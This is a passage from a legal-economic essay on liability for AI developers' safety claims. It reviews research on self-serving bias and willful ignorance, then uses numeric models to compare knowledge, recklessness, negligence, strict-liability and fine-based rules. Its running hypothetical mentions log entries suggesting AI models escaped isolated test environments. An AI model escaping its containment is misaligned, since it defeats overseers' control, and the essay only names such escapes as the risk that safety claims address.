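The researchers told some participants their roles before they read the testimony, and others only after they had read it and made their predictions. When participants knew their roles from the start, the motorcyclist's prediction was on average about $18,600 higher than the driver's, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles later, the average gap was about $6,900, and 6% of pairs failed to settle.

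Because the bonus rewarded accuracy, the larger gap probably reflects sincere beliefs rather than a bargaining tactic. Autor suggests in his notes that timing matters because it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate later. The motivated believer knew about the launch before he opened the report on the four runs, so he was at greater risk of reading it in a biased way.

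The effect may be smaller than these figures suggest. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who knew their roles first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still counted the replication as a success because their results were mostly in the same direction as the original ones. They also found that knowing their roles affected whether participants settled only through the self-serving weight they gave to the legal arguments.

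Giving people more information does not necessarily reduce self-serving bias. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found that negotiators judged fairness in a more self-serving way when they had more background information. Telling people to be objective may not reduce the bias either. Engel and Glockner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, describe an experiment in which participants investigated a case of suspected cheating for either a university or a student. The researchers told them to be fair and objective, but their judgements still leaned towards the side they worked for. A developer's evaluation team could likewise have thorough reports and a sincere commitment to objectivity, and still lean towards the developer's side when judging safety.

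Experience offers only limited protection against self-serving judgement. Stark and Milyavsky studied 468 students at twelve American law schools, but they report that earlier research had found overconfidence and self-serving judgements of fairness among lawyers as well as law students. Spamann (2024) warns that the results of student experiments do not necessarily apply to practising lawyers, partly because being a party to a dispute may affect people differently from representing one. An executive with shares in an AI developer is more like a party, while a press officer who writes what the engineers tell her is more like an advocate.

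*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also discusses a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which found a similar bias. The researchers asked both sides which other districts were comparable to their own. Autor notes that the answers may have been strategic, in which case they would be weak evidence of sincere belief.

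The evidence on auditors is more relevant to outside safety reviewers. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described giving the same accounting cases to 139 professional auditors. Some imagined that the company had hired them, and others that an outside investor had. The first group was on average 30% more likely to conclude that the company's accounts followed the rules. Because the clients were imaginary, the bias might be larger when real fees are involved, or smaller when auditors have a real reputation to protect. Either way, a developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator can't assume that the developer's interests don't influence the evaluator's judgment.

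### Choosing not to know

*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) began a line of research on the avoider's behaviour with a simple game. A participant chose between option A, which paid her $6, and option B, which paid her $5. Her choice also determined whether a stranger got $1 or $5, but she did not know which option was better for the stranger. In one version, she could help the stranger only by giving up a dollar, and in the other, option A was better for both of them. She could click a button, for free, to find out which version she was playing.

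*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025), a review of the research since then, reports that 44% of participants in the original experiment chose without clicking. Dana, Weber and Kuang found that participants behaved less generously in such treatments than when everyone could see the consequences. They concluded that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to others or to themselves. Not clicking lets them take the $6 without knowingly harming anyone.

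This result has held up better than the one about predicting a judge's award. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed it in a double-blind experiment designed to rule out other explanations. Across 14 published studies, Grossman and Hua counted 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) who avoided the information, although the rate in individual studies ranged from 16% to 73%. The largest analysis, *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues, 2023), combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. In it, 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when participants received the information.

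Some participants who don't click are just inattentive, as Grossman and Hua point out. But people often seek out the information when it won't make them feel obliged to give anything up, which suggests that many of the others are avoiding it to keep an excuse. Ignorance is more common under time pressure and when the information has a higher price. Both conditions are familiar before a product launch, when an executive doesn't have time to read a technical report. They also make it harder to tell whether an executive who left a report unopened was avoiding it or was busy.

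A participant in the game knows exactly what she is declining to learn, while an executive at the invented developer may have only a vague feeling that a report will be unwelcome. She also acts anonymously and risks only a few dollars of a stranger's money. The executive has stronger reasons to look, because avoiding a report about escaped models may cause far more harm and he may later have to explain himself in court. But he may also have much more to lose from what he finds.

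### Optimism inside companies

Mid-level managers in mortgage securitisation seem to have believed in the housing market on which their business depended, even with large sums of their own at risk. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong examined the homes these managers bought and sold for themselves. If, in 2004–2006, the managers had privately expected a crash, they would have sold early or bought less. On average they did neither. The study could not show that their pay had caused the belief.

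Sincere optimism can also lead to fraud. In *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting* (2012), Catherine Schrand and Sarah Zechman examined 49 companies that the SEC had penalised for misstating their accounts. They judged that about a quarter of the misstatements met the legal standard for intent. In the rest, the first misstatement reflected optimism that was not necessarily deliberate. When the expected results did not arrive, executives had to admit the error or exaggerate further, and their later misstatements were more often intentional.

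A safety claim could follow the same path. Suppose the motivated believer publishes his sentence about isolated environments in March, and in May the network team confirms that the four connections were real. He must then either correct an assurance that customers have relied on or repeat it knowing it is misleading. By the time anyone sues, he may be lying, and the court may find it hard to establish when he stopped believing the sentence.

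Schrand and Zechman's sample contains only companies that the SEC pursued, so it cannot show how many optimistic companies corrected themselves in time. They also had to rely on records made by other people to infer what executives believed. The executives in their sample already faced liability for fraud, and the fact that many began with an honest mistake does not show that liability for carelessness would have prevented those mistakes.

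In *Organized Illusions* (1997), the securities law scholar Donald Langevoort explained how whole companies can come to believe their own misleading statements. Managers summarise information as they pass it up, and they have reasons to make their own work look good. Senior executives then fit what they hear into their existing picture of the company, which they are slow to revise because changing course is expensive and disruptive. Companies also tend to promote confident people. Langevoort thought this optimism often survives because it keeps employees working hard and persuades customers and lenders to stay. A company may therefore have little reason to correct it until something goes badly wrong.

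After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. He reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 flights, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. Feynman thought the managers might have given their figure to reassure the government and protect their funding, or might have sincerely believed it because they communicated so badly with their engineers. He could not tell from the numbers alone which explanation was true.

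The economist Roland Bénabou modelled how such beliefs spread in *Groupthink* (2013). In a simplified version, each member of a group decides how much effort to put into a shared project and eventually receives

θ × [αe + (1 − α)E]

where θ is the value of the project, e is the member's own effort, E is the average effort of the others, and α is the share of the outcome that depends on the member. People also enjoy looking forward to a good outcome. A member who receives bad news about θ can face it or ignore it. Facing it leads to better decisions but spoils the hope.

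Suppose the news is that θ is negative, so every extra effort does damage. If the others ignore it and carry on, a realistic member still suffers most of the harm when α is small, and can do little to prevent it. This makes the truth more painful to face, and so more tempting to ignore. Bénabou called this "mutually assured delusion". If the others' optimism would instead benefit the realist, the truth is less painful and denial tends not to spread. An engineer with shares in a developer about to release a dangerous model is closer to the first case, particularly if she doubts that she could stop the release.

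This theory explains when denial is contagious, but it isn't evidence that denial is common. It does fit an observation in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* that people find it much easier to keep a biased belief when all their peers share it. It also casts doubt on the motivated believer's possible defence that his colleagues read the log the same way. If they all had a stake in the launch, their agreement supports his reading less than the agreement of one engineer who had no stake.

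There seem to be no comparable experiments on the staff of AI developers. Many employees hold shares, so their financial stakes can be large. If a survey found that they were more confident in their employer's safeguards than outsiders were, that would not prove that their stakes caused the difference. People who think the work is too dangerous may never join, or may leave. That would leave a more optimistic staff even if nobody had changed their mind. Financial stakes can also encourage alarm. A researcher whose funding depends on public concern about AI has some reason to interpret four odd log entries as escapes.

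### Sanctions and procedures

A large enough reward for accuracy might correct beliefs that a stake has distorted. The $1 bonus in the 1995 experiment was evidently too small. But in a later stage of Zimmermann's study, participants who could earn a larger payment for accurate recall remembered the bad news about their test scores better. Apparently they still had the memory but failed to retrieve it when they had no reason to.

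Other results are less encouraging. In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (2023), Benjamin Enke, Uri Gneezy and colleagues offered students in Kenya more than a month's income for correct answers to problems that people often get wrong. The students took much longer to answer but hardly improved. The two studies don't contradict each other, because these problems involved ordinary reasoning errors rather than self-interested beliefs. Together they suggest that a sanction works best when someone already knows the right answer but would prefer not to recall it. A developer who has never run the necessary test doesn't have that answer to recall.

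The prospect of a lawsuit is also a weaker incentive to be accurate than a payment in a laboratory. Zimmermann's participants knew, when they had to remember, that they would be paid for accuracy. An executive approving a safety claim faces a small chance of a penalty years later, and he will think the chance even smaller if he is sure the claim is true.

Procedures may be more promising. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) used the motorcycle case again, with 49 pairs of business students. In about half of the pairs, the researchers warned both students that people often overlook weaknesses in their own case and asked them to list those weaknesses before negotiating.

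| | No list | List of own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between predictions of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

In the pairs without a list, the motorcyclist nearly always predicted a higher award than the driver. With the list, the driver's prediction was about as likely to be the higher one, so the remaining disagreements no longer followed the participants' interests. The list probably made the difference, because a warning alone had no effect in the researchers' earlier work. Participants who received only the warning expected the other side to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

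These percentages come from nine failures without the list and one with it, so the true effect could be considerably smaller. Babcock and colleagues also acknowledged that students might have guessed what the researchers wanted. Spamann, however, reported in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists despite Intervention* (2020) that the bias survived the remedies he tried.

A developer could adapt the method by asking whoever approves a safety claim to write down the best evidence against it. The motivated believer would then have to note that nobody had checked the network records, which might prompt him to check them. But neither the opponent nor the judge saw the students' lists, whereas a developer's list could become evidence in a lawsuit, so staff might leave out the most damaging evidence.

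People who avoid information need a different remedy. In experiments by Grossman, far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose whether to see the information, and fewer still when they saw it unless they opted out. A developer could therefore attach the test report to the approval form instead of leaving it in a separate folder. Vu's *Combatting Willful Ignorance* also suggests making the ethical option the default. She warns that strongly moralistic messages may threaten people's self-image and so encourage avoidance, although she says this needs more systematic testing.

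### Responsibility for beliefs one did not choose

In *Derry*, Lord Bramwell refused to treat unreasonable belief as a moral fault. Twelve years earlier, the mathematician William Clifford had argued the opposite in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). He imagined a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner doubts whether it is safe, but repairs would be expensive. He reminds himself that it has survived many voyages, trusts in Providence, and dismisses suspicions about the builders. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is sound. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford held him responsible for the deaths because "he had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him".

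One objection to Clifford is that people do not choose their beliefs. The philosopher William Alston argued this in *The Deontological Conception of Epistemic Justification* (1988), observing that nobody can start believing that the United States is still a British colony, even for an enormous reward. If we cannot control our beliefs, it seems unfair to blame the motivated believer for thinking that the four entries were a logging error.

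A common reply is that people control their beliefs indirectly, by deciding what to read, whom to ask and when to stop. The shipowner could have ordered an inspection, and the motivated believer could have asked for the network records. On this view, each is to blame for how he inquired, not for the belief itself.

Gideon Rosen, in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004), argued that this reply excuses more people than it seems to. In his view, someone who acts wrongly out of ignorance is to blame only if the ignorance resulted from an earlier occasion when they knowingly did wrong. A manager who thought "I ought to check this" but didn't would be blameworthy, while one who never thought a check was necessary did nothing he knew to be wrong at any stage. Bias makes the second case common because it affects people's sense of how much checking is enough.

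William FitzPatrick replied in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (2008) that people can be blameworthy without knowingly doing wrong. He argued that they are to blame for their ignorance if others could reasonably expect them to have avoided it, given their abilities and opportunities, and they failed because of faults such as overconfidence, arrogance or laziness. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had defended punishment for negligence on similar grounds in 1961. He thought people could be punished even if the danger had never crossed their mind, provided they had a normal capacity to take care and a fair opportunity to use it.

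The experiments support both sides of this dispute. If people still think they are immune to bias after being warned about it, it is hard to insist that the motivated believer should have noticed his own. But he only needed to follow a procedure that works whether or not he suspects himself, such as writing down the evidence against his claim or asking someone with no stake in the launch to read the log. Because such procedures take people and time, FitzPatrick's and Hart's position is more persuasive for a company with plenty of both than for an engineer who has to warn users within the hour.

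Rosen's argument is also weaker against holding someone responsible for publishing a claim than for believing it. The motivated believer may not have chosen to think that the entries were an error, but he did choose to publish an unqualified assurance without mentioning them. The law can hold him liable for that choice without calling him dishonest, the stigma Bramwell wanted to spare the tramway directors.

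Clifford thought the shipowner would be just as guilty if the ship arrived safely, because he had formed his belief in the same way. But the law on misleading statements generally does not apply to a developer whose careless assurance happens to be true, unless the assurance also implied tests that nobody had run.

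## What each standard does to a developer's incentives

The law mostly ignores a careless claim that turns out to be true, so a developer that publishes without checking is taking a gamble. The liability standard determines how attractive that gamble is. A small model helps compare the standards by showing what kind of behaviour each one rewards. Its numbers are all invented, so it can't be used to work out how large real penalties should be.

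### When checking pays

A developer is considering a safety claim that has a 20% chance of being false. Publishing it would earn the developer 10. The developer can first run a check that costs 2 and detects a false claim 90% of the time. If the check finds a problem, the developer drops the claim and earns nothing from it. If the developer publishes a false claim, there is a 50% chance that someone exposes it, and the developer may then have to pay a sanction, S.

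Before any sanctions, publishing unchecked earns 10. A developer that checks first will publish if the claim is true (80%) or if it is false and the check misses the fault (2%), so on average it earns:

0.82 × 10 − 2 = 6.2

Checking therefore costs the developer 3.8, which is 2 for the check itself and 1.8 in lost earnings from the false claims it stops. A developer that cares only about money will check if doing so reduces its expected sanctions by more than 3.8.

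Under strict liability, an unchecked claim is both false and exposed 10% of the time, so the expected sanction is 0.1S. Checking lowers it to 0.01S. The saving of 0.09S is greater than 3.8 if S is above about 42.

Under negligence, a developer that checked pays nothing, provided courts always recognise proper care. Checking saves the whole 0.1S, so S has to exceed only 38 to make checking worthwhile. This threshold is slightly lower than under strict liability because the developer avoids liability even if its check missed the fault.

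Under recklessness, the plaintiff needs evidence of warning signs. If signs provable in court exist a quarter of the time, the expected sanction for an unchecked claim falls to 0.025S, and S must exceed 152 to make the developer check. This assumes that the developer decides whether to check before it knows whether there are signs. If it knows first, it will check when signs are present and S is above 38, but no sanction will make it check when they are absent.

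Under a knowledge standard, a developer never gains by checking its claim, because it isn't liable for a false claim unless it knows the claim is false. The willful blindness doctrine doesn't close this gap, because it requires a high probability that the claim is false, and 20% is well short of that. The knowledge standard does deter outright lying. Once a check has shown that a claim is false, publishing it would earn 10 and cost half of S on average, so the developer will drop the claim if S is above 20.

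Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, noticed the same problem with AI models' false statements. If liability requires recklessness or something worse, they wrote, "model creators might seek to avoid liability by not inquiring" into what their models say. They also doubted that negligence would solve it, because developers might spend on standard warnings and then argue that nobody could reasonably have relied on the model. A developer could attach similar warnings to its safety claims. If those warnings led courts to excuse half of the developers that had not checked, S would have to exceed 76 instead of 38.

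Keeping fewer records is another way to avoid liability. If a developer reduces the share of cases with provable warning signs from 25% to 10%, the sanction needed under recklessness rises from 152 to 380. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes common legal advice against writing down dangers, since an opposing lawyer could use the documents to persuade a jury. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites evidence from cyber insurance that companies bury investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Laws that require developers to publish what they know cannot fully make up for this, because the value of such transparency is limited by the information developers have, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes.

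### When the speaker underestimates the risk

So far the developer has known that its claim has a 20% chance of being false. The motivated believer, whose stake in the launch has biased his judgement, sincerely thinks the chance is only 2%. He expects an unchecked claim to be false and exposed 1% of the time, so the sanction he expects under negligence is 0.01S. He also expects the check to stop very few claims, so he puts its total cost at 2.18. He will check only if S is above 218, almost six times the figure for a realistic developer.

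The courts in this example make no mistakes. They would hold the motivated believer liable whenever someone exposed a false claim that he had not checked. But a sanction for false claims can influence him before he makes a claim only to the extent that he thinks it might be false, and his bias makes that seem less likely to him.

A regulator could instead fine developers for skipping the check. Suppose it inspects 30% of published claims and fines any developer that did not check, whether or not the claim was false. Even if the motivated believer is sure his claim is true, he knows he hasn't checked it. His expected cost from skipping the check is 0.3 times the fine, so a fine above about 7.3 is enough to make him check.

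| Rule | Sanction needed for a realistic developer | Sanction needed for the motivated believer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | None is enough | None is enough |
| Recklessness | 152 | 872 |
| Negligence | 38 | 218 |
| Strict liability | 42 | 242 |
| Fine for skipping the check | 12.7 | 7.3 |

The fine can be smaller partly because inspectors catch 30% of the developers that skip the check, while only 10% of unchecked claims are both false and exposed. But this higher detection rate is not the main reason the fine works on the motivated believer. If inspectors looked at only 10% of claims, a realistic developer would need a fine of 38, the same as under negligence. The motivated believer would need a fine of about 22, a tenth of the sanction he would need under negligence. He needs a smaller fine than the realistic developer because he expects the check to rule out few of his claims.

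Corts (2013) reached a similar result in a more elaborate model, where buyers also draw conclusions from companies' claims. He found that penalizing claims a company has not tested often improves buyers' information beyond what a ban on false claims achieves alone. A company that is optimistic about its product thinks a penalty for false claims is unlikely to apply to it, but it knows when it has not run a test.

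Some countries already have such rules. As Corts explains, Canada's Competition Act bans false claims and separately bans claims about a product's performance that are not based on adequate testing. Companies have argued that the testing rule violates free speech because it also covers true claims. Canada's Competition Tribunal refused to apply the rule in a 2006 case, after the government offered essentially no evidence to justify it, but upheld the rule in 2008. Corts was an expert witness for the government on the constitutional question. In the United States, the FTC treats an objective claim made without a reasonable basis as deceptive, although it also considers whether the claim turned out to be true.

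A fine for skipping the check cannot replace the rule against lying. With no sanction for known falsehoods, a developer could run the check, ignore the result and publish, earning 8 instead of 6.2 and paying no fine.

The inspectors also have to tell a real check from a sham. A developer could avoid the fine by running a cheap test designed to find nothing. *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) found little evidence that companies' internal compliance programmes prevent misconduct, and argued that they may largely be window-dressing that reduces legal liability. This is a serious problem for AI safety, where experts still disagree about what a good test is.

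The fine can also force developers to run checks that are not worth their cost. If each published falsehood does harm H, checking a claim with a 20% chance of being false prevents 0.18H of harm on average, which exceeds the check's cost of 3.8 if H is above about 21. But if the chance is 2%, the check is worthwhile only if H is above about 121. A regulator may not know whether a developer that says "2%" is biased or right. *Finite Optimal Penalties for False Advertising* (Corts, 2014) finds that claims made without testing can benefit society when testing is expensive, so the best penalty for false advertising is limited.

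In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four considerations in choosing between lawsuits and safety regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm can pay for it, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. A developer usually knows more about its own models than a regulator does, which favours lawsuits. But that advantage is smaller if the developer's interests bias how it interprets what it knows.

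### Who stops speaking

Liability can also lead a developer to publish nothing. Suppose one of its researchers candidly estimates how often a new model will escape its test environment. The estimate would be useful to outsiders, but publishing it would earn the developer only 1, in goodwill. Because the risk is new, the estimate has a 20% chance of being wrong despite every reasonable precaution. As before, someone exposes half of the errors. S is 50, high enough to make a realistic developer check its claims under either negligence or strict liability.

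Under strict liability, the expected sanction for the estimate is 0.2 × 0.5 × 50 = 5. The developer would gain only 1 from publishing the estimate, so it keeps the estimate to itself. It would still publish a profitable assurance, because a checked one earns 6.2 and carries an expected sanction of only 0.5. Strict liability therefore suppresses the statement that is most useful to outsiders but least profitable for the developer. Reducing S does not solve the problem, because under strict liability the developer publishes the candid estimate only if S is below 10 but checks its assurances only if S is above 42.

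A negligence standard would protect the estimate if courts never made mistakes. But suppose courts wrongly find negligence in a fraction e of the cases where a careful speaker turns out to be wrong. The expected sanction is then 5e, and the developer stays silent if e is above 20%. Hindsight bias makes an error rate that high plausible, particularly since courts would see only the estimates that turned out badly.

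Raising damages to influence the motivated believer makes this worse. If S were 220, just enough to make him check under negligence, the developer would withhold the candid estimate once courts wrongly held more than about 4.5% of careful speakers liable.

A recklessness standard protects honest speakers better because a plaintiff has more to prove, but it also requires larger sanctions to encourage developers to check their claims. With S at 160, the developer would withhold the estimate if courts mistook careful speakers for reckless ones more than about 6% of the time. Whether candid speech is safer under recklessness than under negligence therefore depends on how much less often courts wrongly hold careful speakers liable.

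Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, explains why negligence and strict liability affect the amount of speech differently. Under negligence, a driver who takes due care pays nothing for accidents, so he has no reason to drive less. Under strict liability, he pays for all the harm he causes, so he drives only when a trip is worth the risk. Publishing a claim is like taking a trip. At an S of 50, strict liability adds an expected cost of 0.5 even when the developer checks first, so the developer has a reason to make fewer assurances.

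Shavell saw this as an advantage of strict liability. It may be one for promotional claims, since the public loses little if a developer boasts less about its safeguards. But the driver in Shavell's example gets the benefit of his own trip, while a candid estimate mostly benefits people other than the developer. A developer that has to pay for errors in its estimates and receives little of their value will publish too few.

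Strict liability also gives developers more reason to invent better checks, an advantage that matters for a new technology. Shavell noted that companies will do too little of anything that courts leave out of the standard of care, such as research into safety technology. Suppose a developer could invent a check that costs the same to run but finds 99% of falsehoods instead of 90%. Under strict liability with S at 50, the new check would save the developer 0.45 in expected sanctions on each claim it considered and cost it 0.18 in lost earnings, for a net gain of 0.27. Under negligence, the old check already protects the developer completely, so the new one would only reduce its earnings by 0.18. A court could close the gap by requiring the better check, but only after someone had invented it.

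Silence is attractive partly because it carries no penalty. If withholding the candid estimate carried an expected sanction of more than 4, the developer would publish the estimate even under strict liability. Rules that require a company to disclose particular risks work this way, but they can cover only topics that the legislature or regulator thought to list.

Another option is to protect honest disclosures directly. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, participants suggested safe harbours, rules that exempt certain disclosures from liability, so that developers would report risks early enough for others to act. A developer might try to exploit a safe harbour for estimates by labelling its assurances as estimates. That would not always be bad, because a reader is less likely to be misled by "we estimate, from limited tests, that escapes are rare" than by a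 flat promise, and the developer would probably earn less than 10 from the estimate.

### Do lawsuits reduce disclosure?

No study has tested these predictions on AI safety claims. The closest evidence comes from what listed companies tell investors, especially their earnings forecasts.

*Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) examined companies involved in 827 class actions over their disclosures between 1996 and 2005. The companies gave investors less information after the lawsuits than before, even though a 1995 statute had increased their protection from such suits. In *Discussion of "Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior"*, Lowry (2009) thought the decline was robust but questioned what can be concluded from it. One reason for caution is that companies are not sued at random, and one whose forecasts had misled investors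 might have good reason to make fewer of them.

Billings and colleagues found a more selective response among 654 companies that investors had sued over earnings disclosures. These companies also made fewer forecasts overall, but they cut back on forecasts that were positive or confirmed what investors already expected. They forecast bad news more often and earlier. If AI developers reacted the same way, lawsuits would reduce assurances and encourage warnings, which is roughly the effect the law should have.

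Changes in the law provide better evidence about cause and effect, because companies do not choose the timing of those changes. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* found that after state laws made it harder for shareholders to sue managers on the company's behalf, companies issued more earnings forecasts and wrote longer discussions of their results. Stephen Baginski, John Hassell and Michael Kimbrough similarly found in 2002 that Canadian companies, which faced a lower risk of lawsuits, issued more forecasts, and more precise ones, than American companies.

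But Joel Houston and colleagues found the opposite in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*. According to JD Supra, companies in their study made fewer forecasts when they expected the risk of litigation to fall. This may be because companies sometimes disclose bad news early to limit a future lawsuit, and have less reason to do so when lawsuits are less likely.

Lawsuits evidently change what companies disclose. There is reasonable evidence that they discourage optimistic statements, but it is much less clear that they discourage warnings. Investors who sue over forecasts must usually prove scienter, so these studies also cannot show how much more speech a negligence standard would discourage. Moreover, investors learn within months whether an earnings forecast was right, whereas it may take years to tell whether an estimate of catastrophic risk was any good.

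### Uncertain standards and the size of the sanction

A developer that cannot predict what a court will consider reasonable may take too little care or too much. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, worked out when each happens. Let x be the amount of risk a company takes, L(x) the expected harm, and F(x) the chance that a court will find x excessive. Suppose the company is at the level of risk that is best for society and is considering a little more. If it would have to pay for all the harm whenever a court found against it, its expected gain from the extra risk is:

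[1 − F(x)] × L′(x) − F′(x) × L(x)

L′(x) and F′(x) are the rates at which the harm and the chance of liability rise as the company takes more risk. The expression [1 − F(x)] × L′(x) is the additional harm the company expects not to pay for, which tempts it to be careless. F′(x) × L(x) is the increase in what it expects to pay because it is more likely to be held liable for all the harm, including harm that a careful company would also have caused. This tempts it to be overcautious. The company will take too much risk if the first expression is larger than the second, and too little if it is smaller.

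These two temptations need not cancel out, even if courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient. For a developer with a candid estimate, the most extreme form of overcaution is to publish nothing, which gives up very little money and removes any chance of liability.

Economists often recommend raising a penalty to make up for offenders who escape. If each published falsehood does 25 of harm and people expose half of them, the usual advice is to set S at 50. Calfee and Craswell showed that when the legal standard is uncertain, this is correct only in special cases. If companies are already overcautious, the multiplier should be smaller, and sometimes below one. An S of 50 makes the developer check its assurances, but it can also keep the developer from publishing the candid estimate.

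Calfee and Craswell suggested correcting overcaution by reducing the penalty for a slight breach. When a company that falls just short of the standard must pay for all the harm, a small difference in care can greatly change what it owes. If it pays only for the additional harm its carelessness caused, the penalty starts near zero and rises gradually. That removes the reason to be overcautious, although companies that expect to escape liability some of the time may then be too careless.

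Investor damages may be too large. Paul Mahoney argued in *Precaution Costs and the Law of Fraud in Impersonal Markets* (1992) that courts should consider what fraud and its prevention cost society, including the precautions that companies and investors take. When investors trade shares at a price inflated by a false statement, the buyer's loss is usually the seller's gain. Damages based on all the buyers' losses can therefore exceed the cost to society and lead companies to take excessive precautions. This argument is strongest for investors who trade with each other and weaker for a hospital that connects a model to its equipment because of a false assurance, since a patient's injury brings no matching gain to anyone else.

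### Grading the sanction by fault

A graded scheme could vary the sanction with the developer's state of mind instead of relying on one large sanction for everyone. Suppose any developer whose claim proves false must correct it, at a cost of 2. A negligent developer also pays a fine of 20. A developer that was reckless or knew the claim was false pays damages of 100 instead of the fine.

Warning signs are provable a quarter of the time, so an unchecked claim that someone exposes costs on average:

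2 + 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 100 = 42

Since this happens to 10% of unchecked claims, the expected cost of not checking is 4.2. A developer that checked would pay only for a correction, at an expected cost of 0.02. Checking therefore saves 4.18, more than the 3.8 it costs. A developer that lies would also face total sanctions of 102, far above the 20 needed to make it drop a claim it knows is false.

Under this scheme, the developer has less reason to withhold the candid estimate. Publishing it has an expected cost of 0.2 if courts make no mistakes. If courts sometimes wrongly find careful speakers negligent, the developer still publishes as long as this happens less than 40% of the time, compared with 20% under a flat sanction of 50. The scheme can tolerate more of these errors because much of the pressure on careless developers comes from the damages for recklessness, which a careful speaker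 is less likely to have to pay.

But the motivated believer still skips the check, because he expects it to cost him 2.18 and thinks his expected sanction for an unchecked claim is only 0.42. A separate fine of 7 for skipping the check, with 30% of claims inspected, would add 2.1 to that expected sanction. He would then do the check, because skipping it would cost him more.

The table below compares these rules. S is 50 except under the graded schemes. In the rows marked "fallible courts", courts wrongly find 30% of careful speakers negligent when their statements prove false.

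| Rule | Realistic developer checks? | Motivated believer checks? | Candid estimate published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | No | No | Yes |
| Recklessness | No | No | Yes |
| Negligence, accurate courts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Negligence, fallible courts | Yes | No | No |
| Strict liability | Yes | No | No |
| Graded scheme, fallible courts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Graded scheme with a fine for skipping the check, fallible courts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

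The last row looks better than the others partly because it uses more tools, each sized to suit the example. Different numbers could easily change some of the answers. For instance, if courts mistook careful speakers for reckless ones more than 8% of the time, the developer would withhold the candid estimate even under the graded scheme. The risk of such mistakes is a good reason to require strong proof before awarding the heaviest damages, as California does for punitive damages.

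Grading also gives developers more reason to hide evidence, because they pay far less if a plaintiff can prove only negligence. If a developer kept fewer records, so that warning signs could be proved in 10% of cases instead of 25%, the expected sanction for an unchecked claim would fall from 4.2 to 3, and checking would no longer save it money. The fine for skipping the check would restore the incentive to check, but only if inspectors assumed that a check with no record was never done. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* recommends legal requirements to document risks, and outside scrutiny of those documents, for much the same reason.

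Existing law contains most of these sanctions, from corrective orders to damages for fraud, but different statutes impose them and different people enforce them. A developer could therefore face several for the same statement. Even if each is modest, the total for an honest mistake could be high enough to deter the developer from making safety claims, unless courts or regulators take account of what it has already paid.

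Henderson and colleagues proposed a simpler alternative for false statements generated by AI. Developers would be liable only if they had not followed standard practices for reducing the risk, regardless of the state of mind behind the statement. Applied to safety claims, such a safe harbour would make a court less likely to wrongly condemn a careful developer. But somebody would have to decide what the standard practices are and keep them current, and a developer that met them would have little reason to do better.

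### Insurance, reputation and insolvency

Insurance can weaken a sanction or strengthen it. Shavell (1982), in *On Liability and Insurance*, examined how its effect on incentives depends on what insurers know about the behaviour of the people they insure. If an insurer pays the sanction and cannot tell which developers check their claims, it charges them all the same premium, and a developer saves 3.8 by skipping the check. If the insurer can tell, it can charge more to those that do not check. Under strict liability with S at 50, a fair premium would be 5 for an unchecked claim and 0.5 for a checked one. That difference would persuade even the motivated believer to check, because the premium depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk, not his. But he would think the insurance was badly overpriced, so he would probably buy it only if the law made him.

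Reputation works much like strict liability, because customers may leave a developer whose claim proves false, however careful it was. If a developer lost 20 in business when a false claim was exposed, the sanction needed under negligence would fall from 38 to 20. The motivated believer would discount this loss as heavily as a legal sanction. If customers punished an honest error as severely as a false assurance, the candid estimate would also be unprofitable even without legal liability, because it would lose the developer 2 in business on average and gain it 1 in goodwill.

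Raising a sanction above what a developer can pay also adds no deterrence. If a company would go bankrupt after losing 30, it treats a sanction of 38 or 152 as 30, and neither a negligence standard nor a recklessness standard will make it check. A fine of 13 for skipping the check still would, because the company can pay it. Insolvency is an obvious concern with small developers, but the damages from a catastrophe could exceed what even the largest could pay.

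The model also treats the developer as a single person. In a real company, an executive may receive a bonus when a product launches and leave before anyone exposes the claim that helped sell it. The company would pay the sanction, while the executive who decided not to check the claim would lose nothing.
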